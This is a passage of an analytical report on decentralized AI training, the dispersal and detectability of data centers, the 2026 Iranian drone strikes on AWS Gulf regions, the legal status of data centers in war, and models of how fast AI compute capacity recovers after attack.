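Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* assumes about 5 seconds of computing per step for a very large run. At that pace, chips that waited 16 seconds after every step would be idle three-quarters of the time. If the sites exchanged updates only once every 100 steps, the average wait would fall to 0.16 seconds a step, about 3 percent of the computing time.

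Distance itself adds little delay. A signal takes 5 milliseconds to travel through 1,000 kilometers of optical fiber. The difficulty with distant sites is the cost of enough bandwidth between them.

### Exchanging updates less often

In 2023, researchers led by Arthur Douillard at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training. Most later methods build on it.

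1. Every site starts from the same weights and trains its own copy, on its own data, for a fixed number of steps.
2. Each site subtracts its new weights from the shared weights it started with.
3. The sites average these differences. With M sites, shared weights θ and new weights θₘ at site m, the average is:

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ − θₘ)

4. A second optimizer uses Δ to update the shared weights, carrying over some of the change from earlier rounds. Every site then continues from the result.

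Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, simulated how much bandwidth this saves. The table shows the bandwidth needed between sites, in gigabits per second, to keep their chips computing 95 percent of the time.

| Steps between exchanges | 10 billion parameters | 405 billion (Llama 3) | 671 billion (DeepSeek-V3) |
|---|---|---|---|
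| 1 (ordinary training) | 222 | 324 | 687 |
| 10 | 153 | 184 | 391 |
| 100 | 23 | 34 | 72 |
| 300 | 9 | 13 | 28 |

Exchanging data every 100 steps cuts the required bandwidth about tenfold at this level of use. The reduction would be far larger if the owner were willing to leave the chips idle half the time. For the largest model, the required bandwidth would then fall from 324 gigabits a second to 4.3, which an ordinary business connection can approach.

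Spreading training over many sites tends to produce a somewhat worse model. Charles and colleagues measured loss, the prediction error that training tries to reduce, with sites exchanging updates every 30 steps. With eight copies of the model, loss was 3.9 percent higher than in ordinary training at 35 million parameters, but only 1.1 percent higher at 2.4 billion. With two copies, loss was slightly lower than in ordinary training at 2.4 billion parameters and above, but with four it was still 0.3 percent higher at 10 billion. Loss also rose when the sites exchanged updates less often, but the increase was smaller for larger models.

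Making up for a small difference in loss can take a lot of extra computing. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates from these results that a developer going from one copy to eight would need 1.5 times as much computing to compensate. The same trend gives a factor of about 1.6 for ten sites, about 2.5 for a hundred, and 6 for 10,000 copies. The figures for ten and a hundred sites matter most for dispersal, but nobody has tested the trend at a hundred sites with a frontier model.

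*What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (Acker, Becker and colleagues, 2025) reports much greater damage in a small chatbot of about 550 million parameters, trained using eight copies that synchronized every 100 steps. After fine-tuning, it scored 25 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, which is no better than guessing. The version trained the ordinary way scored 33 percent. Switching to ordinary training for the later stages did not repair the model.

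That result is a reason not to rely on loss figures alone, but the settings may have contributed to it. Acker and colleagues report a loss gap of 0.15 to 0.20, at least three times the gap that Charles and colleagues measured for a model of the same size after extensive tuning. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different data.

Google's newer results are more encouraging. The original DiLoCo made every site wait for the slowest, and *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, a 2026 conference paper, calls DiLoCo's exchanges "bandwidth-heavy". *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that removes the waiting. It combines updates from whichever groups of chips have sent them, and groups that fall behind catch up later. With eight groups, the system matched ordinary training on standard tests for models of up to 9 billion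 parameters.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a real training run of a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, using connections of only 2 to 5 gigabits a second. The run finished more than 20 times faster than it would have with conventional synchronization over the same links. It is good evidence that training can be spread over long distances, but weaker evidence that this works for frontier models, which are far larger. In tests with artificial failures, training continued after whole groups of chips dropped out. The paper also reports a simulation of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year. The new system spent 88 percent of its time on useful work, compared with 58 percent for ordinary training that could continue on fewer chips after a failure.

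### Models trained over the internet

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between companies that could use these methods to link several large clusters and communities that could use them to pool machines over the internet. The community projects have the smallest sites, but their models lag far behind frontier models.

The largest full training run of this kind found so far produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of text). Anyone with suitable hardware could join (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). Up to 20 participants contributed at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, so the run needed as few as 160 chips. Participants computed for 20 minutes, then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging updates. The software compressed the updates more than 146-fold, mostly by sending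 only the largest changes and saving the rest for later rounds. INTELLECT-1, an earlier internet run of a model one-seventh the size, needed 8.3 minutes for each exchange.

Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, slightly above the 65.6 percent of LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta had trained conventionally on nearly twice as much text, but it did worse on several other tests. LLaMA-2 came out in 2023, however, and the newsletter *ImportAI 449* (2026) compares Covenant-72B to a model that users would have enjoyed in 2023 or 2024.

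The usual rule of six operations per parameter per token gives the run's total computing:

6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations

Epoch AI's figures imply about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, a frontier model released in 2025, which is roughly a thousand times as much. The gap is probably wider for the newest models.

In the later *Orion-100B*, Steffen Cruz of the company Macrocosmos reports a two-day demonstration with a 100-billion-parameter model on 48 chips in five American data centers. The system divided each copy of the model among 16 chips instead of giving every participant a full copy. By the company's account, training ran at about 65 percent of the speed of chips in one place, not counting pauses to synchronize the weights. To save money, the company stopped training after 1.1 billion tokens, a thousandth of Covenant-72B's total. The demonstration shows that dividing copies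 this way works, but it did not produce a finished model.

Ordinary home connections remain far too slow for conventional training. Epoch AI calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way would take 5,000 years at an upload speed of 60 megabits a second. Better methods have greatly reduced this problem, and Epoch AI now thinks that frontier-scale training over the internet is technically feasible, but it doubts whether such projects can gather enough chips. The projects' computing power has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against fivefold at the frontier, and on those trends they would need about five and a half years to catch up. Based on the sizes of the largest volunteer computing project and the Bitcoin network, Epoch AI thinks these projects could grow 30- to 3,000-fold but are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

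A government could buy the chips and install them in its own buildings without recruiting volunteers, so Epoch AI's main doubt applies less to a state project than to a community one.

### Company networks of large sites

A company can also avoid the loss of quality by exchanging updates at every step over its own fiber. Epoch AI worked out what this would take for a 10 GW training run, far larger than any so far. Its hypothetical design places data centers near 23 American gas-fired power plants, each with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and joins them with 4,800 kilometers of fiber. The model has 72 trillion parameters, and each link carries 6,000 terabits a second:

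72 trillion × 16 bits / 6,000 terabits a second ≈ 0.19 seconds

The signal takes another 0.024 seconds to travel the length of the network, which brings the total delay to about 0.22 seconds after each 5-second step. At worst, a 100-day run would take 5 days longer. Each link would need 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable, but the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of what the data centers would cost to build.

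Epoch AI nevertheless expects companies to build multi-gigawatt campuses before they rely on decentralized training. Training across several sites requires long network links that can fail, more complicated software, and permits in many places. A single campus also lets developers adopt future training methods that need more communication. The main reason to spread out is electricity. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* explains that 5 GW is difficult to find in one place but easier to get from several counties or states together.

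Some companies already spread training over connected sites. Epoch AI reports that Google divided the training of Gemini 2.5 among several nearby data center buildings, and that Nvidia tested a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. In November 2025, Microsoft announced a permanent link between its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are roughly 700 miles (1,130 kilometers) apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, general manager Alistair Speirs describes "a network of sites supporting that one job".

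His description leaves open whether both sites process every step of the same training run. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says that training now includes several kinds of work with different requirements, and the network lets the company assign them flexibly. One site might train the model while another generates data for it.

The linked sites are still large. Epoch AI puts Fairwater Wisconsin at 369 MW of IT power and projects 2,263 MW by the second quarter of 2028. The Atlanta site already has 636 MW. Microsoft is connecting large sites into an even larger system, so an observer has a greater number of conspicuous buildings to watch.

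### Work that divides more easily

Answering customers' questions requires little communication between sites, because each site can hold a copy of the finished model and handle its own share. A model with one trillion parameters at two bytes each would fill the memory of about 25 H100 chips, so even a small site could hold one. Researchers can also run separate experiments at different sites, as long as each fits on the chips available there.

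Reinforcement learning, now a large part of training, falls in between. The model attempts many problems, software scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to favor the successful ones. The chips that generate attempts can use a version of the model that is a few updates old, so they don't have to stop for every update. Epoch AI describes INTELLECT-2, which gathered attempts from more than 800 machines or groups of machines to improve a 32-billion-parameter model. The chips generating attempts did four times as much computing as those adjusting the weights.

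Epoch AI expects much of the computing in a future 10 GW cluster to go to such attempts and to producing artificial training data. If so, the part of a project that needs fast links will be smaller than the project's total power use suggests. An attacker that destroyed the largest site might still stop the central training run, but much of the other work could continue elsewhere.

### What dispersal changes for an observer

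AI computing as a whole is already spread over many sites. In November 2025, the 13 sites Epoch AI tracked, all in the United States, held about 15 percent of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered worldwide. Epoch AI has since expanded its list to 96 sites, with a total of 15.1 GW of IT power. The five largest account for 3.9 GW, or 26 percent, and the other 91 average 123 MW.

A single frontier training run is much more concentrated. In November 2025 Epoch AI projected that the largest run two years later could use 2.5 million H100-equivalents, more than twice the capacity of any site it lists today. That run would need several of today's sites or one of the much larger campuses under construction. Fairwater Wisconsin should reach about 4.5 million by mid-2028, so developers may be able to keep such runs at one site as campuses grow.

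If an owner split 1 GW of IT power evenly among ten sites, each would have 100 MW. Each would need a substantial power supply and as much cooling as about seven of the large fans at Google's Omaha data center provide, so all ten would remain conspicuous. With a hundred sites, each would draw 10 MW, about as much power as many factories, university campuses and ordinary business data centers, and would need less cooling than one Omaha fan provides. Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors might have to monitor clusters of 5,000 chips, which would be sites of about this size. At 1,000 watts per chip, such a cluster needs almost 9 MW when other computing equipment is included.

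Sites that exchanged data infrequently would need more computing to train the same model. If a hundred sites needed 2.5 times as much, the owner would have to extend the run or raise the average site from 10 MW to 25 MW. Exchanging data at every step would avoid the extra computing but require very fast dedicated links to all hundred sites. Neither approach would reduce the number of chips the owner has to buy, which is about 570,000 for a 1 GW project using chips rated at 1,000 watts.

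A centrifuge plant that makes one weapon's worth of uranium a year already draws too little power to stand out, so dividing it among several sites mainly limits the damage from losing one. A data center's owner has to divide the work among dozens of sites before each draws little enough power to be as inconspicuous.

More sites also give an observer more chances to discover that a project exists. Suppose that each of a hundred sites has a 5 percent chance of coming to a rival's attention, independently of the others. The chance that the rival notices at least one is:

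1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4 percent

But on average it would find only five. That could justify a protest or a demand for inspections, but the rival would still not know where most of the computing was. In practice the discoveries would not be independent, because a supplier's records or one well-placed defector could reveal many sites at once.

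## Damage that data centers have suffered

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, had already spread its Gulf business over several sites when Iran attacked it in March 2026. AWS sells computing by region. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) explains that each region has at least three "availability zones", groups of data centers that are physically separate but no more than 100 kilometers apart. AWS had 39 regions in March, including one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. A region should keep working if it loses one zone, but the UAE region lost two in under a day.

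### The strikes

Iran answered the American and Israeli attacks of February 28 by striking Gulf states that host American bases. On the afternoon of March 1, UAE time, one of the three AWS zones in the UAE lost power. AWS (2026) first called this a "localized power issue" in its public log. About five hours later, it wrote that "objects" had struck the data center and started a fire, and that the fire department had cut the power, including the generators, while it put the fire out. The next morning, a second UAE zone and a zone in Bahrain also lost power.

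Nearly 36 hours after it first reported trouble, AWS confirmed that drones were responsible, according to The Stack. Drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the UAE, and a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. AWS reported structural damage, interrupted power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* cites the Uptime Institute's view that this was the first confirmed military attack on a giant cloud provider.

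### How far other sites took over

The first loss went roughly as AWS had planned. Its main storage service, S3, keeps data in several zones and kept working normally. AWS said that customers who ran their applications in more than one zone were unaffected. Some customers who needed new servers had to wait or choose another type because demand had shifted to the two remaining zones.

The system was not designed to handle the loss of a second zone. Requests to store or retrieve data in S3 failed at high rates, and for a time customers could not start new servers anywhere in the region. AWS said the third zone was still running normally, but some services there relied on the two damaged ones. Tom's Hardware lists disruptions at three banks (Emirates NBD, First Abu Dhabi Bank and Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank), the ride and delivery company Careem, and two payments firms.

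Backup zones work well against accidents because accidents rarely strike two places at once. Suppose that each of three zones has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least two fail in the same year is:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03 percent

The 1 percent figure is only an illustration. In a war, zone failures are not independent, because an enemy that can reach one zone can probably reach another 100 kilometers away.

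Distant regions were a much better backup. AWS urged customers to move their work abroad, ideally to Europe. Careem did so overnight, according to daily.dev, a news aggregator. Chan judged the disruption localized and limited compared with AWS's past software failures, which had caused outages around the world. The cost to Amazon was also small. It stopped billing customers in the two regions and had waived an estimated $150 million by about the start of May. That is less than half a percent of AWS's second-quarter revenue of $42.2 billion (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

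### The recovery so far

AWS's forecasts for the UAE grew longer as it learned more about the damage.

| Date in 2026 | What AWS told customers about the UAE |
|---|---|
| March 1 | Recovery is "multiple hours away" |
| March 2, morning (Pacific time) | Recovery will take at least a day |
| March 2, afternoon (Pacific time) | Recovery will be "prolonged" |
| April 30 | Restoring normal operations will take several months |
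| September 15 | Data held only in one zone is beyond recovery; more news "in the coming months" |

By March 3 software repairs had let customers retrieve newly stored files again, but full access to older ones depended on repairs to the damaged buildings. That day AWS stopped posting public updates on the UAE and began sending them directly to affected customers. On April 1 the database company MongoDB, which runs its service partly on AWS, was still reporting significant problems in two UAE zones (*Impaired Cluster Operations*, 2026).

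Bahrain fared worse, because a second zone there failed in April and took the whole AWS region offline, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026). In September, AWS said it had exhausted every option for recovering data that customers had not moved out in time. The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reports that most customers had left before the April failure. AWS has promised to give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

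In mid-November AWS still listed more than 130 UAE services as disrupted. Only five had returned to normal, all on September 15, including the web console and the system that directs internet traffic to the right address. AWS runs these five for customers in many regions, so their return is little evidence of repairs in the UAE. Services listed as disrupted may still partly work. AWS said in April that some customers' work in the UAE was still running normally.

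Recovery is still incomplete after more than eight months, but that period is not a reliable measure of how long repairs take. AWS called conditions in the region unpredictable in March, and fighting has flared up again since. A company has little reason to install new servers in a building that drones may hit again. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that the closure of the Strait of Hormuz has also delayed builders elsewhere in the Gulf.

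### Iran's reasons and later threats

Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military. *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) cites Iran's Fars News Agency as saying that the Bahrain site was deliberately targeted to identify the role of such centers in "supporting the enemy’s military and intelligence activities". By Amazon's account, however, the Bahrain site was the only one of the three that the drones did not hit directly. Iran may have aimed at the site and missed, or it may have chosen its explanation afterwards.

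Nobody has shown publicly that the damaged sites were doing military work. DefenseScoop asked AWS whether the sites held American government or military data, and a spokesperson did not directly answer. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, told the same outlet that sensitive government workloads stay in facilities inside the United States, but that the strikes may have affected contractors' data.

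Sources also disagree about the extent of the destruction. The Iranian news agency ABNA claims in *İran, BAE ve Bahreyn'deki Amazon merkezini vurmuştu* that the attacks destroyed all three of Amazon's data centers in Bahrain and that more than 96 percent of services in the two regions are still down. AWS has confirmed damage in more than one Bahrain zone but has not confirmed that every building was destroyed. The 96 percent figure counts every service marked as disrupted as if it had stopped completely. ABNA also claims that OpenAI's 5 GW project in Abu Dhabi is fully suspended, but EnterpriseAM found that work on major AI projects across the Gulf had generally continued.

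Iran has continued to make threats. On March 11 the semi-official Tasnim agency listed dozens of sites in the region, including Google and Microsoft data centers, as "Enemy Technology Infrastructure", according to The Intercept. Later that month the Revolutionary Guard named 18 companies as potential targets, including G42, the Emirati firm leading the 5 GW project. In October the speaker of Iran's parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, announced a "Persian Gulf Data Authority" to punish governments and firms that help AI companies he considers complicit in attacks on Iran. He told these governments and firms to provide "no finance, equity, land, and energy".

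The threats have not driven builders away, but they have led the UAE to consider dividing the 5 GW project among sites across the country and putting parts of it in underground or blast-resistant structures. Iran used the same protections for its enrichment plants.

### Lost service and lost machines

AWS has not said how many servers the drones destroyed. It says it cannot "restore access" to data in one UAE zone, but not whether the machines burned, got wet or are in a building too damaged to use. It also says it is replacing the affected infrastructure, so some equipment must be beyond repair. The first UAE zone went offline partly because firefighters switched off the power, so the outage does not show how many machines the fire reached.

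On September 26, 2025, an accidental fire among lithium-ion batteries at a government data center in Daejeon, South Korea, took far more systems offline than it destroyed. Officials first counted 647 systems offline and later raised the number to 709, but they said the fire had destroyed only 96. Two weeks later, fewer than half of the 709 were running, so many systems that had survived the fire were still offline.

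The government also lost about 858 terabytes of civil servants' work files in the Daejeon fire, because it had no outside backup of that storage system. On a smaller scale, customers in the Gulf who had no copies elsewhere also lost data for good, while the others could resume work.

Interrupting a data center's work may therefore require much less damage than destroying its computing capacity. At Natanz, by contrast, a power cut alone may have both interrupted enrichment and destroyed enrichment capacity.

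None of these sites was a frontier training cluster, although the disrupted services in the UAE include Amazon's tools for training and running AI models. Ordinary cloud customers can move one by one to whatever capacity is free, but a frontier training run would have to move as a whole, and few other sites would have enough linked chips to spare.

The attacks were also small. Two direct hits and one near miss, by drones rather than heavy missiles, disabled large parts of two cloud regions. A major military power could do far more damage to an unprotected site, though Mazarr's doubt about hitting hundreds of sites would still apply.

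AWS also published running updates on the damage, because a cloud company has to tell its customers what is broken. These gave Iran an account from the owner, which American and Israeli planners lacked at Fordow. ABNA used the updates to argue that the attack had succeeded. The operator of a secret training cluster would have no such customers and so would not need to publish updates.

### How the law treats shared data centers

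Under the laws of war, an attacker must presume that a building is civilian unless there is good reason to believe that it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and that destroying it would bring a definite advantage. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that whether a building meets this test depends on what that particular facility is doing at the time. Its owner's contracts with an army are not enough to make it a lawful target.

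The legal case for attack is clearest for data centers that work only or mainly for the military, which Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, considers lawful targets. He thinks another data center could also become a lawful target while it is training a language model for use in military operations, for example by improving how the model classifies objects, but not because of training it did in the past.

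Most commercial data centers serve many customers. Under what Castellanos-Jankiewicz calls the dominant legal view, one real military use can turn the entire building into a military objective. To attack it lawfully, the attacker must still weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain and take care to limit that harm. Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt argue in Just Security that an attacker able to hit only the part holding military servers would have to do so. But an attacker would rarely know which part that was. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that even cloud providers may be unable to tell what a given data center supports.

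The armed forces that use commercial clouds share some of the responsibility. Castellanos-Jankiewicz says mixing military and civilian work in one place could itself raise legal concerns if it makes an attack more likely or more harmful to civilians. The rules are also weaker because the United States, Israel and Iran have not joined all of the relevant treaties.

A factory that makes only weapons raises few of these problems. An enrichment plant is less clear-cut, because the same cascades can produce reactor fuel, and Iran has always called its program peaceful. But shutting down a centrifuge hall doesn't stop banks or delivery companies from working, so there are fewer civilian services to weigh against the military gain.

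These rules govern how states fight once they are at war. A government that bombed a rival's AI project in peacetime would first have to justify using force at all, and the UN Charter allows force only in self-defense or with the Security Council's authorization. It would be difficult to claim self-defense against an unfinished model that might become dangerous, especially if the attacker could not show what the data center was training.

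## What survives an attack and how fast the rest is replaced

An attack on a centrifuge hall or a data center destroys machines, but the owner may still have its product, spare equipment, trained people and suppliers. Iran seems to have kept most of its enriched uranium while losing much of its ability to make more. An AI developer would probably still have its models and keep getting new chips, so it would mainly lose chips it already had.

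### What Iran still has

Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent is probably the most important material to survive. The 440.9 kilograms it held in June 2025 contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the 25 kilograms that the IAEA counts as significant for a weapon. In March 2026 Grossi, the agency's head, said just over 200 kilograms had been in the tunnels at Isfahan at the last inspection and was probably still there, according to Telegraph India's *Iran’s highly enriched uranium likely still stored at undamaged Isfahan tunnel complex*. He believed Natanz still held some too, and that the strikes might have destroyed some of the rest.

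Nobody has been able to check whether Iran's stock of enriched uranium has moved. In June 2026 Grossi spoke of a "widespread impression" that it had not, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. On November 18 he said the agency had been unable to keep track of the uranium for about 18 months, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. The Business Times reports that another 8,599.6 kilograms, enriched to lower levels, is unaccounted for.

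Iran may also find the stock hard to use. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing the damage to the nuclear programme* describes it as "largely intact but trapped" under the bombed site at Isfahan. US intelligence agencies watch the site and are highly confident they would notice an attempt to dig the uranium out. But Iran may have moved some of it before or during the bombing.

If Iran can reach the stock, it needs few centrifuges to finish the job. Just before the strikes it had nearly 4,000 machines that were not running, and the European Council on Foreign Relations thinks this made them less vulnerable to blast, so some may be salvageable. Suppose that only 400 of them still work, and no better than Iran's oldest model, at 0.8 SWU a year each. Together they would deliver 320 SWU a year. On Iran Watch's figures, five weapons' worth of fuel takes 560 SWU from the 60 percent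 stock and 19,460 from natural uranium:

560 / 320 ≈ 1.75 years

19,460 / 320 ≈ 61 years

The industry around the plants fared worse. The strikes damaged many of the workshops that made and assembled centrifuges. They also destroyed Iran's only plant for turning uranium into the gas that centrifuges use, its only mill for processing ore, and its main facility for making uranium metal. The council judged that Iran could replace the metal facility fairly quickly or use existing laboratories. Iran would need a new gas plant mainly if it could not reach its stock of enriched uranium, or did not want to be seen reaching it.

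Israel also killed an estimated 11 to 20 nuclear scientists. The council expects that Iran has trained many others. According to Enikos' *Περιορισμένες οι νέες ζημιές στο πυρηνικό πρόγραμμα του Ιράν παρά τον πόλεμο*, Albright distinguishes between knowledge, which everyone agrees bombs cannot destroy, and practical know-how, which he thinks they can. The distinction is reasonable for centrifuges, because people cannot learn to balance a rotor from a drawing.

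### How long the strikes delayed Iran

American estimates of the delay differ. The Defense Intelligence Agency's leaked early assessment put it at only a few months, according to Fortune (2025). Later assessments gave a somewhat longer delay. Before the strikes, US intelligence agencies thought Iran could make enough weapon-grade uranium and build a bomb in three to six months. Afterwards, they thought it would need nine months to a year, according to The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say*. Those ranges imply an added delay of three to nine months.

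By May 2026, after two months of a second war, the estimate had not changed. The White House still stood by Trump's word "obliterated".

Much of the conflict comes from measuring two different things. The intelligence estimates concern the time to a first bomb, which the surviving uranium keeps short even if every known plant is in ruins. The plants have been out of action for much longer than nine months, and as of October Grossi had seen no sign of repairs. Not even Israel claims that Iran is enriching now, and it is unclear how long a restart would take, according to The Straits Times' *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*.

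The year in the intelligence estimate starts when Iran decides to build a weapon, so Iran has not necessarily finished one in the 17 months since the strikes. Iran's case shows that an owner may choose not to rebuild, which will matter for data centers too.

### What a destroyed cluster leaves behind

Model weights are much easier to save from an attack than uranium. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up 2 terabytes, which fit on an ordinary hard drive and can be sent to another city over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about 27 minutes. Each site then has a complete set of weights, whereas a state that splits its uranium between two stores has only part of it in each.

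Destroying the data center that trained a finished model would leave the owner with the model but with fewer chips to run it or train the next one.

An attack during training would do more harm, but developers regularly save the state of a run because faults often interrupt it. The saved state is several times larger than the weights because it includes the running averages that guide each update, but it is still only a set of files, and the owner can resume from a recent copy at another site. The owner could lose the whole run if every copy was in the same building, much as customers in the Gulf and civil servants in South Korea lost files they had kept in one place.

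A secretive developer may want to keep few copies of its model weights, because each copy could be stolen. The projects that guard their weights most closely could then lose the most in an attack.

Research knowledge mostly survives as well. Code and records of experiments are also files, and researchers usually work in offices away from the data center. Albright's point about know-how partly applies here, because keeping tens of thousands of chips working together takes skill. But a company with several large sites has more than one team that can do it.

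Most chips would survive too, unless the attack were enormous. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI data that count 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI had identified the owners of 15.7 million of them, but had located the data centers for only 15 percent of the total. It later located data centers with 44 percent of computing capacity, which still leaves more than half outside those sites. According to the paper, satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones.

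### A rule for recovery

New chips arrive so fast that they can soon outnumber the ones an attack destroyed. Let C be the owner's installed computing capacity on the day of the attack, and suppose that it was on course to double every T months. Without the attack, it would reach C × 2^(t/T) after t months. The attack destroys a fraction f of C, but new chips go on arriving as planned, so the owner instead has:

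C × (2^(t/T) − f)

This is back to C when 2^(t/T) = 1 + f, or:

t = T × log₂(1 + f)

If the owner's total capacity doubles every seven months, as the record for a single site has, the loss of 90 percent takes about half a year to make good:

7 × log₂(1.9) ≈ 6.5 months

By this measure, even losing everything would delay the owner by only seven months, because it had already planned to add that much capacity in that time.

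The next table shows how far the owner falls behind where it would have been without the attack, a gap that can remain even after it returns to its old level.

| Time since the attack | Capacity, as a multiple of the level before it | Delay relative to the original path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 23 months |
| 6.5 months | 1.0 | 6.5 months |
| 12 months | 2.4 | 3.2 months |
| 24 months | 9.9 | 0.9 months |

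The delay shrinks because the number of chips lost stays the same while the owner's total grows. After two years the missing chips would have been only 8 percent of the total. But because the owner had less capacity throughout, its chips could do about 22 percent less computing over the two years than planned.

Seven months may be too short a doubling time for total capacity, because the capacity of the largest site can grow faster than the total when companies put more of their chips in one place. A doubling time of ten months would raise the recovery time to 9.3 months. The result also does not depend much on continued growth. If capacity had been doubling every seven months before the attack but deliveries then stayed at their level on the day of the attack, replacing the lost 90 percent would take about 9 months.

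The rule depends much more on whether the deliveries continue at all and whether the owner has the sites, power and money to use them. Because it describes new capacity rather than repairs, Amazon's not having restored its damaged Gulf regions after more than eight months would not contradict it if Amazon added enough chips elsewhere. But much of the planned growth in AI computing is on campuses that already hold chips, so an attack could also delay buildings that the rule assumes will be ready, and new chips cannot run without a building and a power supply.

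### A model of larger attacks

*Can the U.S. and China Deny AI?* (2026) estimates the delay from attacks on a whole country's AI computing. The estimate starts with the amount of computing a project would need to reach a given level of AI, such as superintelligence. This amount is measured in effective compute, which combines the number of operations with gains from better algorithms. For example, if a better algorithm halves the operations a model needs to reach the same score, the same chips provide twice as much effective compute.

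The other inputs are a forecast of global computing by Romeo Dean, Epoch AI data on how each country's chips are distributed, and a model of software progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The author removes computing from the forecast to represent an attack, then calculates how much later the country reaches the target.

| Scenario | What the attacker destroys | Effect |
|---|---|---|
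| Minimal | Either 50 to 90 percent of installed computing or chip production, but not both | Very little delay from losing data centers alone; a peak nearly ten times as large from losing chip production |
| Medium | Both together | Not much more delay at the peak, but a later attack still works |
| Maximal | Both, and then 90 percent of new computing every month | Much the longest delay |

The author suggests treating such attacks as a delay of roughly one to five years. An attack during the last year before superintelligence delayed it by at most three years in any scenario. Even on a conservative count, an attacker would have to destroy several dozen sites in the territory of a nuclear power. That is fewer than the hundreds that Mazarr expects, but far more than Iran's three enrichment sites.

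The finding about attacks on data centers alone agrees with the recovery rule. An attacker who leaves chip production intact destroys only existing chips, and most of the chips that a growing project will use have not been made yet.

China would also find such an attack harder than the United States would. It has less ability to strike across an ocean, would face more sites, and would damage its own supply by attacking production, because it depends on foreign chips. In the model, China has about 14 percent of the world's AI computing at first and 9 percent by the time of the attack. In the data that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, China has 1.12 million of the 20.2 million chips, or 5.5 percent. If the lower figure is right, China would have less computing to lose, and less to use in an AI race, than the model assumes.

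A government could also recover part of the loss by pooling what remained. In the model, it gives nine-tenths of the country's surviving computing to the leading company, which uses all of it for research and development. The effect is large because companies normally divide a country's chips among themselves and use many of them for customers. Suppose that the leading company has 20 percent of the country's computing. The model assumes that customers take up 37 percent of the leader's share, so research gets 63 percent of it:

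Before the attack: 0.20 × 0.63 ≈ 12.6 percent of the original national total

After losing 90 percent and pooling the rest: 0.10 × 0.90 = 9 percent

The country has lost nine-tenths of its chips, but the leading project has lost less than a third of its computing for research. If the attacker had hit only chip production, pooling the country's chips would have given the project about seven times as much computing as before. The author therefore warns that a weak attack could speed up the project instead of slowing it.

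The arithmetic treats all chips as interchangeable, but after an attack on the largest data centers, the pooled chips would be scattered over many smaller ones. They would be better suited to experiments than to one large training run. Taking chips from banks, hospitals and other customers would also cause disruption that the leading project does not face.

### How much the result depends on its assumptions

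Software progress is the most uncertain input, and the length of the delay is sensitive to it. Faster progress shortens the delay because the owner can reach its compute goal with fewer chips, including those that survive the attack. Suppose a project needs ten times its present effective compute and its hardware was doubling every seven months. If an attack destroys 90 percent of its chips and stops all new deliveries, better software must supply a hundredfold gain.

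| Doubling time of software efficiency | Time to target without the attack | Time after the attack | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 11 months | 40 months | 29 months |
| 12 months | 15 months | 80 months | 65 months |

Halving the speed of software progress more than doubles the delay in this example, from about two and a half years to almost five and a half. Both cases are extreme because they assume that no new chips arrive for years, but they show that the three-year limit depends as much on how fast algorithms improve as on the effects of bombing.

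Software progress also needs computing, because researchers test ideas by running experiments. The AI Futures Project's model includes this link, so in the strike model an attack slows research as well as training. The strength of the link is unsettled. If researchers can find most improvements with small experiments, the surviving chips will be enough. But if AI systems do much of the research, as they do near superintelligence in the AI Futures Project's model, losing the chips they run on could slow research more, though the owner would keep any progress already made.

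The model also assumes that the country keeps to its original investment schedule, or spends whatever it takes to do so. Its author admits that an attack would frighten private investors and insurers, and that the state might or might not replace their money. The recovery rule can include this. If deliveries fall by a fraction s for any reason, the time to regain the old level becomes:

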